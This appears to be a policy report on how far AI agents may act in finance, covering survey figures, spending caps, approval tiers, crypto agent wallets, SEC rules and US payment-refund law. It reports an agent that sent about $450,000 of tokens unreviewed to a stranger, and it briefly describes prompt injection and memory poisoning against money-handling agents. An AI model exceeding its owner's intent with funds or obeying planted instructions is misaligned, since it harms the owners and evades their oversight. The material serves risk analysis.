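The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, run with the FCA, has some of the most detailed figures on how far firms let their agents act. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

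Most of these agents had little freedom. Agents supported decisions at 80% of the firms, carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%, and needed human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2% of the firms had agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time. The shares add up to 150%, so firms could evidently report more than one level.

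No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Financial Times.

The British percentages represent very few firms, since 2% of 105 is about two and 9% is about nine. The firms described themselves, and a firm answering its own regulator has some reason to choose the more modest label. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence only about the participants. The survey also counts firms rather than money, so a large bank with one very active agent has no more weight than a small insurer with none.

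The survey is also limited to agents that firms deploy. A British broker that accepts orders from customers' agents could truthfully report that it has no autonomous agents of its own, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how common unsupervised trading is among retail customers.

By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. An agent that acts within predefined rules has some autonomy, but it would not count towards the 2% in the British survey.

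The results on oversight are more worrying. Although 94% of the firms that completed the survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed to understand outside systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, as 凤凰网 reports. Many firms would therefore struggle to show an examiner how their agents behave, so it is probably good that few let them make payments.

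### Signing off an agent

FINRA doesn't prescribe the steps for approving an agent internally, but its advice and rules suggest what they could be. Suppose the operations desk of a mid-sized broker wants an agent to invest idle cash for 1,000 clients who have agreed to it. The agent would choose from a short list of bond funds and place about one $500 order per client per day.

The trading desk writes down the agent's task and the accounts and data it needs. Compliance and technology staff then ask whether the agent has to send orders. It could instead prepare a list of proposed purchases for an employee to submit, which would keep it out of the trading system, as FINRA suggests. If the desk can show that this would be too slow, the staff move on to testing. They can replay past trading days, feed the agent stale prices, plant hostile instructions in a document it reads, and cut the connection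 halfway through an order to see whether it sends the order twice.

An agent that places 1,000 test orders without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 1,000 orders a day, that would be up to three mistakes daily. The estimate also assumes that live trading resembles the tests, which it won't during a market panic.

The team therefore sets limits that hold even if the agent fails. It names a supervisor and the employees who may stop the agent without asking anyone, and it amends the written procedures. It might then approve the agent for 50 clients for three months. The team would review that approval again if the agent got a new model version, an extra tool or a higher limit.

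To choose the limits, the team can estimate how much money a faulty agent could move before anyone stops it:

*exposure = order size × orders per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop*

Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop and sends four $500 orders a minute in one client's account. With a daily cap of $5,000, the broker's system blocks further orders once that day's orders in the account reach the cap.

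| Who notices, and how long it takes to stop the agent | Orders attempted | Exposure without a cap | Exposure with a $5,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic alert, 2 minutes | 8 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| An employee, 50 minutes | 200 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| The morning shift, 8 hours | 1,920 | $960,000 | $5,000, or $10,000 if the cap resets overnight |

Without a cap, the damage depends on how quickly someone reacts, and 50 minutes is realistic because Knight took about 45. With the cap, the agent reaches its limit after two and a half minutes, so a slow reaction adds little to the damage. Most accounts would also run out of money well before the agent reached $960,000, unless it kept selling and rebuying with the same money.

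Exposure is the amount at risk, and the loss depends on what the agent did with it. If the agent bought $100,000 of a heavily traded bond fund by mistake, the broker might resell it at a loss of about $200. With a thinly traded share, the same mistake could easily cost $10,000. If the agent had paid the money to a fraudster, the whole $100,000 might be gone. An agent that makes payments therefore needs a much lower cap than one that buys funds.

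A cap for each client doesn't protect the firm if a fault affects every account at once, as it might after a bad model update. With 1,000 clients, a $5,000 cap still allows $5 million of unwanted orders, so the firm needs an overall cap too. Both caps have to be in the broker's own system, where the agent can't change them. They should count orders waiting to fill as well as completed ones, or an agent could queue up far more than the limit.

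Caps also block legitimate orders. A $5,000 limit on sales, for example, could keep a client from leaving a falling fund. The team could set a higher limit for sales, or let an employee lift it.

### Which actions a person should approve

Instead of relying on these limits, a firm could have an employee approve every order. The employee may spot an order that makes no sense for the client, which matters because a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Approval also slows herding among agents. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such herding by autonomous AI could amplify market volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

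But people can't properly check large numbers of orders, as Mills warned. If one employee spends 30 seconds on each of the broker's 1,000 daily orders, the work takes more than eight hours. The employee will soon approve each one in two or three seconds. The firm then has records of 1,000 reviews that nobody really carried out. Those records may be worse than none, because managers and examiners will rely on them.

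Tiered approval reserves people's attention for the actions that need it. The firm sorts actions by amount and by novelty, meaning how far an action departs from what the client or the agent has done before. The broker in the example might use these tiers:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 in a fund the client already holds | The agent acts, and staff check a sample afterwards |
| More than $500 and up to $5,000, or the client's first purchase of a fund on the list | One employee approves beforehand |
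| More than $5,000, or anything outside the list | Two employees approve, and one contacts the client |
| A change to contact details, bank details or the agent's own limits | The agent has no access |

If 950 of the 1,000 orders fall into the lowest tier, an employee who would have had 30 seconds for each order can spend ten minutes on each of the other 50, enough to look at the client's file and ask a question. The 22% of British firms whose agents need approval only for certain actions presumably do something similar, though the survey figures don't show which actions those are.

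Whether the recipient is new matters as much as the amount. A $300 payment to a new recipient may deserve more attention than a $3,000 payment to the client's landlord, because fraudsters often begin with a small test payment. The firm should check its own records to determine whether a recipient is new, rather than rely on the agent, because a planted message could make the agent treat a stranger as a known recipient.

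An agent could unintentionally avoid a check on orders over $500 by splitting a $4,000 purchase into eight equal orders, so the firm should add up orders over a day or a week. A fixed threshold also protects clients unequally, because a $500 mistake is a serious loss for someone with $1,500 in savings.

Tiered approval only works if the firm really checks its samples and enforces its limits, and the British figures on monitoring suggest that many firms aren't ready to do that. For those firms, FINRA's advice to keep agents out of trading and payment systems is the better starting point. A firm that wants to go further can test its reviewers each week by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and making sure they can't reach the market. If the reviewers approve them, the firm should fix the review before it gives the agent more freedom.

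## Coinbase and crypto wallets: agents that can send money irreversibly

FINRA's suggestion to keep agents out of payment systems is aimed at brokers. Some crypto companies now build accounts and wallets for agents. The most restricted let an agent do little more than trade. Others let it send coins to any address, and no bank or card network can get them back.

### Coinbase for Agents

Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June 2026. The customer connects an existing Coinbase account to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and decides what the assistant may do there. The product works more like a permission than the separate account described in SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026).

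In its launch post, Coinbase compared this to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account. The comparison was premature, because the company was still promising limits on trade size and spending "soon". According to its product documentation, customers can now cap the value of each order and the total value of orders in any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces both caps on its own servers, where the agent cannot change them. But neither cap applies unless the customer sets it, and the agent can trade over 900 pairs of crypto assets as well as US shares and futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date).

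The caps don't apply when an agent closes a position, so they can't stop it from exiting a losing trade. They also don't cover transfers between the customer's own portfolios, so an agent with access to two could refill one from the other.

Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it only with what they are willing to risk. Robinhood requires this separation, while Coinbase leaves it optional and offers it only for ordinary crypto trading. US futures, which can lose money very quickly, are available only in the customer's default portfolio, so anyone who wants an agent to trade them has to give it access to that portfolio.

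The strongest safeguard is that the agent can't withdraw crypto or cash, except to buy market data and research. It can pay up to 5 USDC at a time to data companies that Coinbase has selected. USDC is a stablecoin, a token designed to keep the value of one US dollar. The payments are final and use x402, a protocol Coinbase created for paying over the web. A customer can tell the agent to spend no more than 20 USDC on research, but Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce this limit. Unless another account control stopped it, an agent stuck in a loop could spend 1,000 USDC in 200 payments.

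Whether a person approves an order depends partly on how the AI company designed its assistant, and the company could change that design without consulting the exchange. When Coinbase tested its connection, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, whereas ChatGPT placed the order in one turn, though customers can also place orders through confirmation cards in ChatGPT. Claude's desktop version refused most of the orders that its web version accepted.

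Coinbase tells customers that they are "solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing any trades". But in the launch post it suggested having the agent schedule a $20 purchase every day for two weeks, with the advice "Set it and forget it", which would leave those purchases unreviewed.

Coinbase Advisor, the in-app agent that gives customers recommendations, comes from a subsidiary registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and with the futures regulator as a trading adviser. Robinhood, by contrast, says its in-app agent is not an adviser. Coinbase notes that registration doesn't imply a regulator's endorsement, but the subsidiary's registration does settle who owes the customer an adviser's duties. That question remains unsettled when a customer connects an outside model to the same Coinbase account.

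### Wallets that an agent controls

A private key is a secret code that authorises transfers from a blockchain address, and anyone who has it can move the coins held there. In an ordinary exchange account, the exchange keeps the keys. The agent has only a permission, which the customer can revoke in the account settings but not by deleting the chat.

Coinbase does not let agents withdraw money from its exchange accounts, but it also offers wallets that give them wider powers. In May it let agents operate wallets on Base, a blockchain it developed, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* page describes a separate product that lets an agent send money as well as trade. The keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and the model has no access to them, which should stop an outsider from tricking it into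 revealing them. Developers can cap spending per session and per transaction. The agent can send USDC to any Ethereum address, according to Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*.

Circle, the company that issues USDC, splits control of the key. Circle's *Agent Wallets* says the company can't move the funds without the user's authorisation but screens every transfer against sanctions controls before sending it to the blockchain.

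TON Docs' *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a developer preview on the TON blockchain in which an agent creates and keeps its own key, and the owner has a different one. According to TON Docs, the owner can watch transactions, revoke the agent's key and withdraw the remaining funds. No company has to approve a transfer. The developers warn that nobody has audited the contracts and advise people to experiment only on a test network.

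| Product | Who controls the keys | Can the agent pay a stranger? | What can stop a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | Coinbase | No, apart from small payments to listed data companies | No withdrawal tool exists |
| Coinbase's Agentic Wallets | Coinbase's infrastructure, on the user's behalf | Yes | Caps per session and per transaction |
| Circle's Agent Wallets | Split, so Circle can't act alone | Yes | Spending policies and sanctions screening |
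| TON's agentic wallets | The agent, with a separate key for the owner | Yes | The owner, by revoking the agent's key in time |

The TON owner's power to revoke works like a kill switch. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that kill switches in algorithmic trading usually rely on regulated intermediaries and central control. An agent with its own key may have neither. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend letting the AI propose a payment while a separate, rule-based system checks and executes it. Coinbase's server-side caps follow this pattern. A wallet contract could enforce similar rules, but its owner would have to choose them and trust the code.

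### A $450,000 gift to a stranger

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which ran its own wallet on the Solana blockchain, read a post on X from a stranger who asked for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent 52 million of its own tokens, 5% of the total supply, worth up to $450,000 according to CertiK's *Stablecoin Compliance in the Age of Agentic Commerce*. No person reviewed the transfer and no compliance system flagged it.

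The developer later explained that a crash had wiped the agent's memory, including its record of what it owned. The stranger's plea led the agent to pay something, but the memory failure helps explain why it paid so much, so this was only partly a case of manipulation. The dollar figure may overstate what the stranger could have received, because selling 5% of a small token's supply at once would probably have pushed the price down. The basic facts are still serious, though CertiK has an interest in alarming crypto firms because it sells them security services.

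A cap of $500 per transaction, enforced outside the model, would have limited the loss to about a thousandth of that sum, and a list of permitted recipients would have prevented it. The transfer would have been impossible with Coinbase for Agents.

Attackers can deliberately exploit the same weakness through prompt injection. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that hold funds, calls prompt injection the most direct threat to an agent's integrity. An attacker who manipulates a financial agent can get money from it, not just the embarrassing answer a chatbot might give. The survey also covers attacks that corrupt an agent's stored memory. These can influence its decisions in later sessions, when the customer has no reason to suspect anything. In an experiment the survey cites, injected instructions spread from one agent through a network of others.

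Mao and colleagues used academic papers, protocol documents and incident reports to identify 12 ways in which a failure in one part of a system can cause harm in another, such as a manipulated model leading to an unauthorised transfer. They mark several as speculative because few works support them directly. The survey shows that these attacks are possible but doesn't give the rate at which customers lose money to them, so insurers couldn't use it to calculate a sensible premium.

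Keeping the key away from the model protects the key, but a manipulated agent can still request payments that the wallet allows. The amount at risk then depends on the spending caps and permitted recipients, and on whether the wallet provider or the agent enforces them.

### Whose identity to check

Banks and exchanges must establish who their customers are and watch for money laundering. These "know your customer" checks assume that the customer is a person or a company. Mao and colleagues ask who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet: the person who deployed the agent, the company that supplied the model or the developer of the software around it. They warn that criminals could exploit this ambiguity by passing money through a chain of agents until nobody can tell who owns it.

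With Coinbase for Agents, the customer is the account holder, whom the exchange has already identified. Coinbase applies its usual transaction monitoring to payments by agents, but it can't tell from a login whether the account holder wanted a particular payment. A person signs in to the wallet described in Base's documentation with a code sent by email, which proves only that somebody controls a mailbox. Buying coins to fund the wallet may involve further checks. If an agent creates its own key on a public blockchain, there may be no company that can ask for a name.

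Some advisers propose an additional "know your agent" check. KPMG recommends finding out who built an agent, which data and tools it uses, what it may do and how its behaviour differs from its owner's. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that regulators consider verifiable identities for financial bots, tied to a legal entity. Such identities would help investigators find a responsible person after a theft, but would do less to prevent one, because an identified agent can still act on a planted message.

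Monitoring is also harder because fraud models are trained on human behavior. People rarely make 300 payments in a morning, but an agent that pays for each data request may do so every day for legitimate reasons.

Many small payments can also look like structuring, which means splitting a transaction to avoid a report to the authorities. This is a crime in the United States, where financial firms must report cash transactions above $10,000. An agent's stablecoin payments aren't cash, so they don't trigger that report. But firms must also report suspicious activity, so compliance teams look for similar patterns in electronic transfers.

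Suppose a customer caps an agent's wallet at $500 per transaction and then asks it to pay a $6,000 invoice. The agent sends 12 payments of $500 to a new address within a minute. It split the payment to get around its cap, and neither it nor the customer meant to deceive a regulator, but to a compliance officer the payments look much like a launderer's. KPMG tells firms to distinguish "healthy automation from micro-structuring", which is good advice but hard to follow from the payments alone. A firm that flags every burst will create more alerts than its staff can handle, while exempting agents will lead launderers to use them. The officer would need to see the invoice and the customer's instruction, and if the agent comes from outside the firm, the AI company may have the only copy of the instruction.

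### Who is the money transmitter?

A business that accepts money from one person and passes it to another is generally a money transmitter, which needs federal registration and state licences. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that state money transmitter law leaves questions about payments by AI agents unsettled.

An exchange that keeps the customer's coins is the clearest case of a money transmitter, since it controls the money and can refuse a transfer. The AI company behind the assistant is a much weaker candidate because it never receives the money, although it may choose the recipient and the amount. Someone who moves only their own money generally isn't a transmitter, even if they use software to do it. That changes if they collect money from friends and have an agent pass it on for a fee.

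Mao and colleagues propose that the person who deploys an agent prove their identity, that the operator of the infrastructure monitor for money laundering, and that the agent itself count as an automated process with no regulated status. They base this on international guidance that treats a business as a regulated crypto provider if it transfers crypto assets for others. The proposal is sensible because, as they note, no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions, and the fines and closures a regulator can impose on a company would have little effect on a program.

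But their arrangement needs an operator. Coinbase could be the operator for its wallets, though how far it counts as a transmitter may depend on how much control it has over the keys. Circle's split key makes the question harder, because Circle can't move the money alone but can decline to help. When an agent runs on its owner's computer and signs with its own key, there may be no money transmitter, because the people who publish the wallet software don't handle the money and the owner is spending their own. The lighter conditions that app stores place on such wallets leave the same gap.

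A stablecoin payment does involve one other company, the token's issuer. The Department of the Treasury's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed in April, would require issuers to run programmes against money laundering and sanctions evasion. *Treasury's AML Rule for Stablecoins Is Out* (Pratt, 2026) reported in July that rules from other agencies were still missing and that firms would not have to comply until January 2027. An issuer can help stop known criminals, but it cannot tell when an agent has misunderstood its owner.

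### The SEC staff's conditions for an interface

Securities law has gone further than payments law in describing what software may do without a licence. The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), published on 13 April, covers websites, browser extensions and apps that help people trade crypto securities, including shares in the form of blockchain tokens. The user specifies what to buy, how much and at what price. The interface turns this into commands the blockchain can process, and the user signs them with a self-custodial wallet, whose provider has no access to the private key.

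The staff "will not object" to the company behind the interface operating without registration as a broker-dealer if it meets a long list of conditions. The company must let users change any default settings and give them educational material. It may not encourage specific trades or say that one route offers the "best price". If there are several routes, users must be able to see and sort them by objective factors such as price or speed. The software may use only parameters that the company has disclosed beforehand and that outsiders can verify.

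The staff also restrict how the company earns money. It may charge the user a fixed fee or percentage that doesn't vary by asset or trading venue, but it may not accept payment from venues for sending them orders. It must vet the venues, disclose conflicts of interest and state prominently that the SEC doesn't regulate it as an interface provider.

This statement is the closest thing to advance clearance for software in any of the American cases, but it has no legal force, and the SEC's commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it. It lapses after five years unless they act.

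### Where discretion begins

The interface may not exercise "any control or discretion" over a transaction beyond the functions the staff describe. The company also cannot rely on the statement if it gives investment advice, routes orders, executes trades or has access to users' money. McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces*, a law firm's summary, likewise places the boundary at execution, order routing, discretion and custody, and an agent may cross it on all four counts.

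Compare a plain order form for tokenised shares with an agent that a company runs for users, who tell it to "buy something promising":

| What the staff require | The order form | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user identifies the security, amount and price | Meets it | Fails, because the model chooses them |
| The software follows disclosed parameters that outsiders can verify | Can meet it | Very difficult with a language model |
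| The company gives no recommendations or advice | Can meet it | Probably fails |
| The company has no access to the user's key or money | Meets it with a self-custodial wallet | Fails if the company's server holds the agent's key |
| The fee doesn't depend on what the user buys | Can meet it | Can meet it |

In a case in between, a user might type "buy ten tokenised shares of this company for no more than $2,000" into a chatbot, which fills in the order form and waits for the user to sign. If a conventional program then prepares the transaction, the company has a decent argument that the chatbot is only a more convenient way to enter the order. The argument weakens if the software also picks the trading route. Alston & Bird (2026) list optimisation tools among the issues the staff left open.

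A standing instruction is even harder to classify. If a user tells an agent to buy $100 of a token after each 2% fall, the user has set most of the terms in advance, and the staff do allow default settings. But the agent signs each purchase without the user present, so somebody would have to decide whether it is still "user-initiated".

The conditions also rely heavily on disclosure to a person. The law firm Cahill's alert *A Ghost at the Table* (2026) notes that crypto trading sites are designed on the assumption that a human will read the terms and click "I agree", which is wrong when an agent visits the site. An interface could show an agent every warning the staff require without the agent passing them on to the user.

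An agent that falls outside the statement isn't automatically a broker. The staff described circumstances in which they won't object, and every other case still depends on the legal definition. The company could argue, as AI developers might in the Robinhood case, that it doesn't carry out trades for others, but it would do so without the staff's assurance. The statement also covers only broker registration, not the rules on investment advisers.

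### SIFMA's objections and the developers' case

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, responded in a June letter to the SEC. SIFMA (2026) called the statement a significant departure from how the agency had historically defined a broker. Earlier relief had usually kept a regulated firm somewhere in the transaction. Now an unregistered company can earn a fee on each trade with no broker involved. SIFMA also objected that the staff had made this concession for crypto alone, without addressing whether the same interface for ordinary shares would need registration.

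SIFMA's most practical objection concerns supervision. An interface provider doesn't have to tell the SEC that it is relying on the statement, and no examiner visits it. The agency may learn of a breach only from tips and complaints. SIFMA suggested that providers notify the SEC and periodically attest to their compliance, which would be much cheaper than full registration. It also asked who would be responsible for errors, fraud and faulty code, and how identity and money-laundering checks would work.

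SIFMA's point about supervision is a good one, even though its members have a commercial reason to complain, since they pay for the registration that their new competitors would avoid. Supervision matters more for agents than for order forms because an examiner can read an order form's code but can learn how an agent behaves only by watching it trade.

The Solana Policy Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes decentralised networks, had already responded on 1 April to similar arguments in an earlier SIFMA letter. It accused SIFMA of treating software as a middleman. The institute argued that brokers need rules because they hold customers' assets, decide where to send orders and may have conflicts of interest, but that many of these risks disappear if users keep their own keys and sign their own transactions. It added that the blockchain leaves a public record of each trade.

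This argument is persuasive for software that does exactly what the user specifies. A public record is less help when an agent has bought the wrong token, because it proves the purchase but can't reverse it. The Solana Policy Institute also conceded that existing registration and conduct rules should apply, as far as appropriate, to a person or company that takes custody of customers' assets or "exercises discretion over execution". The developers and the brokers' lobby are therefore closer on agents that a company runs for its customers than they appear in their letters.

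The disagreement between the developers and SIFMA would return if a customer ran a trading agent at home. The model would pick the trades and sign them with its own key, but it would do so for its owner, and people who trade for themselves aren't brokers. The developers could argue that there is no middleman. SIFMA could reply that the customer takes all the risks of using one without the protection. SIFMA wants the SEC to set the boundary between wallets and brokers through formal rules, after public comment, and notes that a crypto advocacy group has also asked for rules more durable than a staff statement.

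## Payments: who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Most cryptocurrency transfers are final, but American law gives people who pay from a bank account or by credit card some rights to a refund. Lawmakers wrote those rules for payments by people. The rules protect customers well when a thief steals a password, but much less when the customer's own software makes a mistake.

### How OpenAI's Dots pay

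On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, personal agents that keep working between chats, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a personal account previously generally needed a plan starting at $100. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices the price of a customer's new television has dropped by $300 and, once the customer approves, asks the shop for a refund.

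In the United States, subscribers can also have a dot buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November. *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (박정환, 2026) describes the steps. The dot picks a product and prepares the order on the shop's website. The customer then sees the merchant, items, total, card and delivery details on one screen, and approves the order with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, which the dot uses to pay. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for a gift costing about $100, and the dot suggests a set of herbs and requests approval for a total of $66.30.

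The approval covers only what the screen shows, so the dot must ask again if anything important changes before it pays. For now, a person approves every Wallet purchase. But *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time.

Dots can also spend the user's money without the Wallet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they can make purchases through accounts the user connects. With the user's approval, they can also sign in to websites with saved passwords, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026). Many online shops keep a customer's card on file, so an agent that has signed in may be able to buy something without a fingerprint check.

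Some of these purchases will go wrong. 凤凰网科技 also cites ShellBench, a benchmark drawing on more than 10 million anonymised real interactions, on which the most advanced agents failed over a third of the time. Most of those failures probably had nothing to do with payments, and an unfinished purchase may cost nothing. Even so, with a failure rate this high, it is hard to treat a mistaken payment as a freak event.

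### What users agree to

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms*, which covers Dots, makes users responsible for what a dot does. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give it, and they must set appropriate limits, review its actions and monitor their accounts. On purchases, OpenAI tells them: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." If something goes wrong, they must promptly raise it with the bank or payment provider. The section contains no promise to repay anyone for a dot's mistake.

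A user could still bring a claim against OpenAI, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and a new subscriber at most $100. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, and people in Britain and the European Economic Area have separate terms. Most disputes go to arbitration, but a user may take an individual claim to a small claims court, which is probably more practical for a loss of this size.

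Users can limit how much the model spends, but only OpenAI can make it misread fewer instructions, and a $240 cap gives OpenAI little financial reason to do so. The argument for making users responsible is still a fair one, because only they know what they wanted, and a company that repaid every regretted purchase would attract many dishonest claims.

These terms bind only the user and OpenAI. A bank's duty to refund its customers comes from federal law, and customers cannot waive it by contract.

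### When a bank must refund a transfer

Regulation E is the main protection for bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over from the Federal Reserve in 2011 and republished it as *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* (2011). It covers debit cards, online banking and payment apps, but not credit cards. ChatGPT Wallet accepts only credit cards, so Regulation E matters for agents that reach a bank account some other way, for example with the customer's online login.

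Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer "furnished" with the access device, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to initiate transfers, including an online banking password.

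This exclusion applies even when the person given the card takes more than the customer allowed. If a customer lends a debit card to a cousin to withdraw $100 and the cousin withdraws $900, the customer is liable for the full $900 under the official interpretation of Regulation E.

In cases of fraud, however, the CFPB confirms in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a transfer is unauthorised if a third party makes it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by deceiving the customer. A bank could argue from the plain wording that a customer who gives a password to a fraudster has also furnished it, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains, but the official interpretation rejects that argument.

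The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly they report it. Someone who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a thief has their access device can lose at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. A customer who also fails to report a transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it has unlimited liability for further transfers made after the 60 days and before the report. To hold the customer liable for amounts above $50, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented the transfers.

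Because of that last condition, a late report may cost the customer nothing extra if the thief strikes only once. The steps matter when the thief comes back:

| What happens | Total stolen | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes $2,000, and the customer reports it within two business days of learning of the theft | $2,000 | $50 |
| The customer knows but waits, and the thief takes another $2,000 a week later | $4,000 | $500 |
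| The customer still reports nothing, and another $2,000 goes 70 days after the bank sent the first statement | $6,000 | $2,500 |

An agent could help a customer stay in the first row by checking the account every morning, but it could have the opposite effect if it handles all the paperwork and the customer stops reading statements.

A customer's negligence doesn't raise these limits. Someone who wrote a PIN on the card keeps the same protection, so a bank can't increase the customer's share of the loss merely by arguing that the customer was foolish to trust software with a password. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. It normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

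### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so the agent itself can't be the "person" who initiated a transfer or to whom the customer gave a password. A court would have to find another way to apply the regulation to a payment made by an agent.

The law could treat the agent as the customer's tool, as American contract law generally does with electronic agents. The customer would then have initiated the payment, much as someone who sets up a standing order initiates each instalment, so the payment would not be unauthorised.

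Alternatively, the court could consider the AI company behind the agent. The company is an organisation, and a customer who stores a bank password with it has arguably furnished it with an access device. The company would then be in the cousin's position, and the customer would be liable even when the agent exceeded its instructions.

The customer pays for the agent's mistake under either reading, but the second gives them a clear way to stop being liable for further mistakes: telling the bank that the AI company no longer has permission. Disconnecting the agent in the assistant's settings might not be enough, because the exclusion ends only when the customer notifies the bank.

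A customer might have a better argument if the bank gave the agent its own digital token. An access device has to be something the *consumer* may use, and a token that works only for the agent arguably isn't one. The exclusion would then not apply, and the bank would have to prove that the customer had authorised the payment. The bank would reply that the customer did so by connecting the agent. That argument is strong if the payment was close to what the customer asked for, but much weaker if the customer asked the agent only to check a balance.

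In a June 2021 answer on a related problem, the CFPB states that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into providing account information "has not furnished an access device". That answer protects the tricked consumer, but it does not cover a consumer who willingly gave a password to an honest AI company whose software a fraudster later manipulated.

An AI company could also take on a bank's duties. Regulation E applies to a non-bank that issues an access device for accounts at other institutions with which it has no agreement. A start-up that gave customers a code for spending from any bank account might have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers. OpenAI avoids these duties because the Wallet works only with credit cards.

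### How credit-card disputes differ

Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which limits customers' liability for unauthorised use to $50, however late they report it. But Regulation Z defines unauthorised use more narrowly. A charge does not count as unauthorised if the person using the card had "apparent" authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that the person had permission.

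In *Martin v. American Express* (Alabama appeals court, 1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that this was not unauthorised use, because the cardholder had voluntarily handed over the card. A bank could make the same argument against a customer whose AI agent was told to stay under $500 and spent more, since neither the shop nor the card issuer saw that instruction.

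Credit card customers can dispute even charges they authorised. If the goods never arrive or differ from what the merchant agreed to supply, the customer can generally report a billing error within 60 days of the statement and withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Card networks run a parallel procedure, the chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. A customer who paid by bank transfer usually has no such claim against the bank, and the money has already left the account.

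Wallet customers keep these protections. 박정환 explains that the merchant decides on refunds and cancellations, while the card issuer handles disputes. But the last four digits on the receipt may not match the customer's card, because the dot pays with a substitute number. This could confuse someone searching for a purchase they don't recognise.

None of this helps much if the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Regulation Z protects customers from merchants and thieves, but has no category for bad choices by a customer's assistant.

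### One $2,000 payment, three ways

On Tuesday 8 December, a customer tells an agent to rent a holiday flat "from next Friday" for up to $2,000 and to book it without asking for approval. The agent has the customer's online banking login and a credit card. It does not use the Wallet, because that would require the customer to approve the booking on a screen.

| What goes wrong | Who probably pays if the money left a bank account | Who probably pays if it went on a credit card |
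|---|---|---|
| The agent books the wrong Friday | The customer | The customer |
| A fake listing tricks the agent into paying a fraudster | The customer, but the law is unsettled | The merchant or its bank |
| A thief steals the login or card number | The customer's bank, apart from $50 or more | The card issuer or the merchant, apart from $50 at most |

In the first version, the agent books a non-refundable flat from 11 December, but the customer meant the 18th. Plenty of people would have made the same mistake. The payment went to the right merchant for the right amount, and the owner of the flat did nothing wrong. Regulation E doesn't help the customer on either reading of "person", and there is no billing error, because the flat is available as booked. The customer can ask the owner to move the dates or claim against the AI company, subject to its liability cap. The bank would have little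 reason to offer anything.

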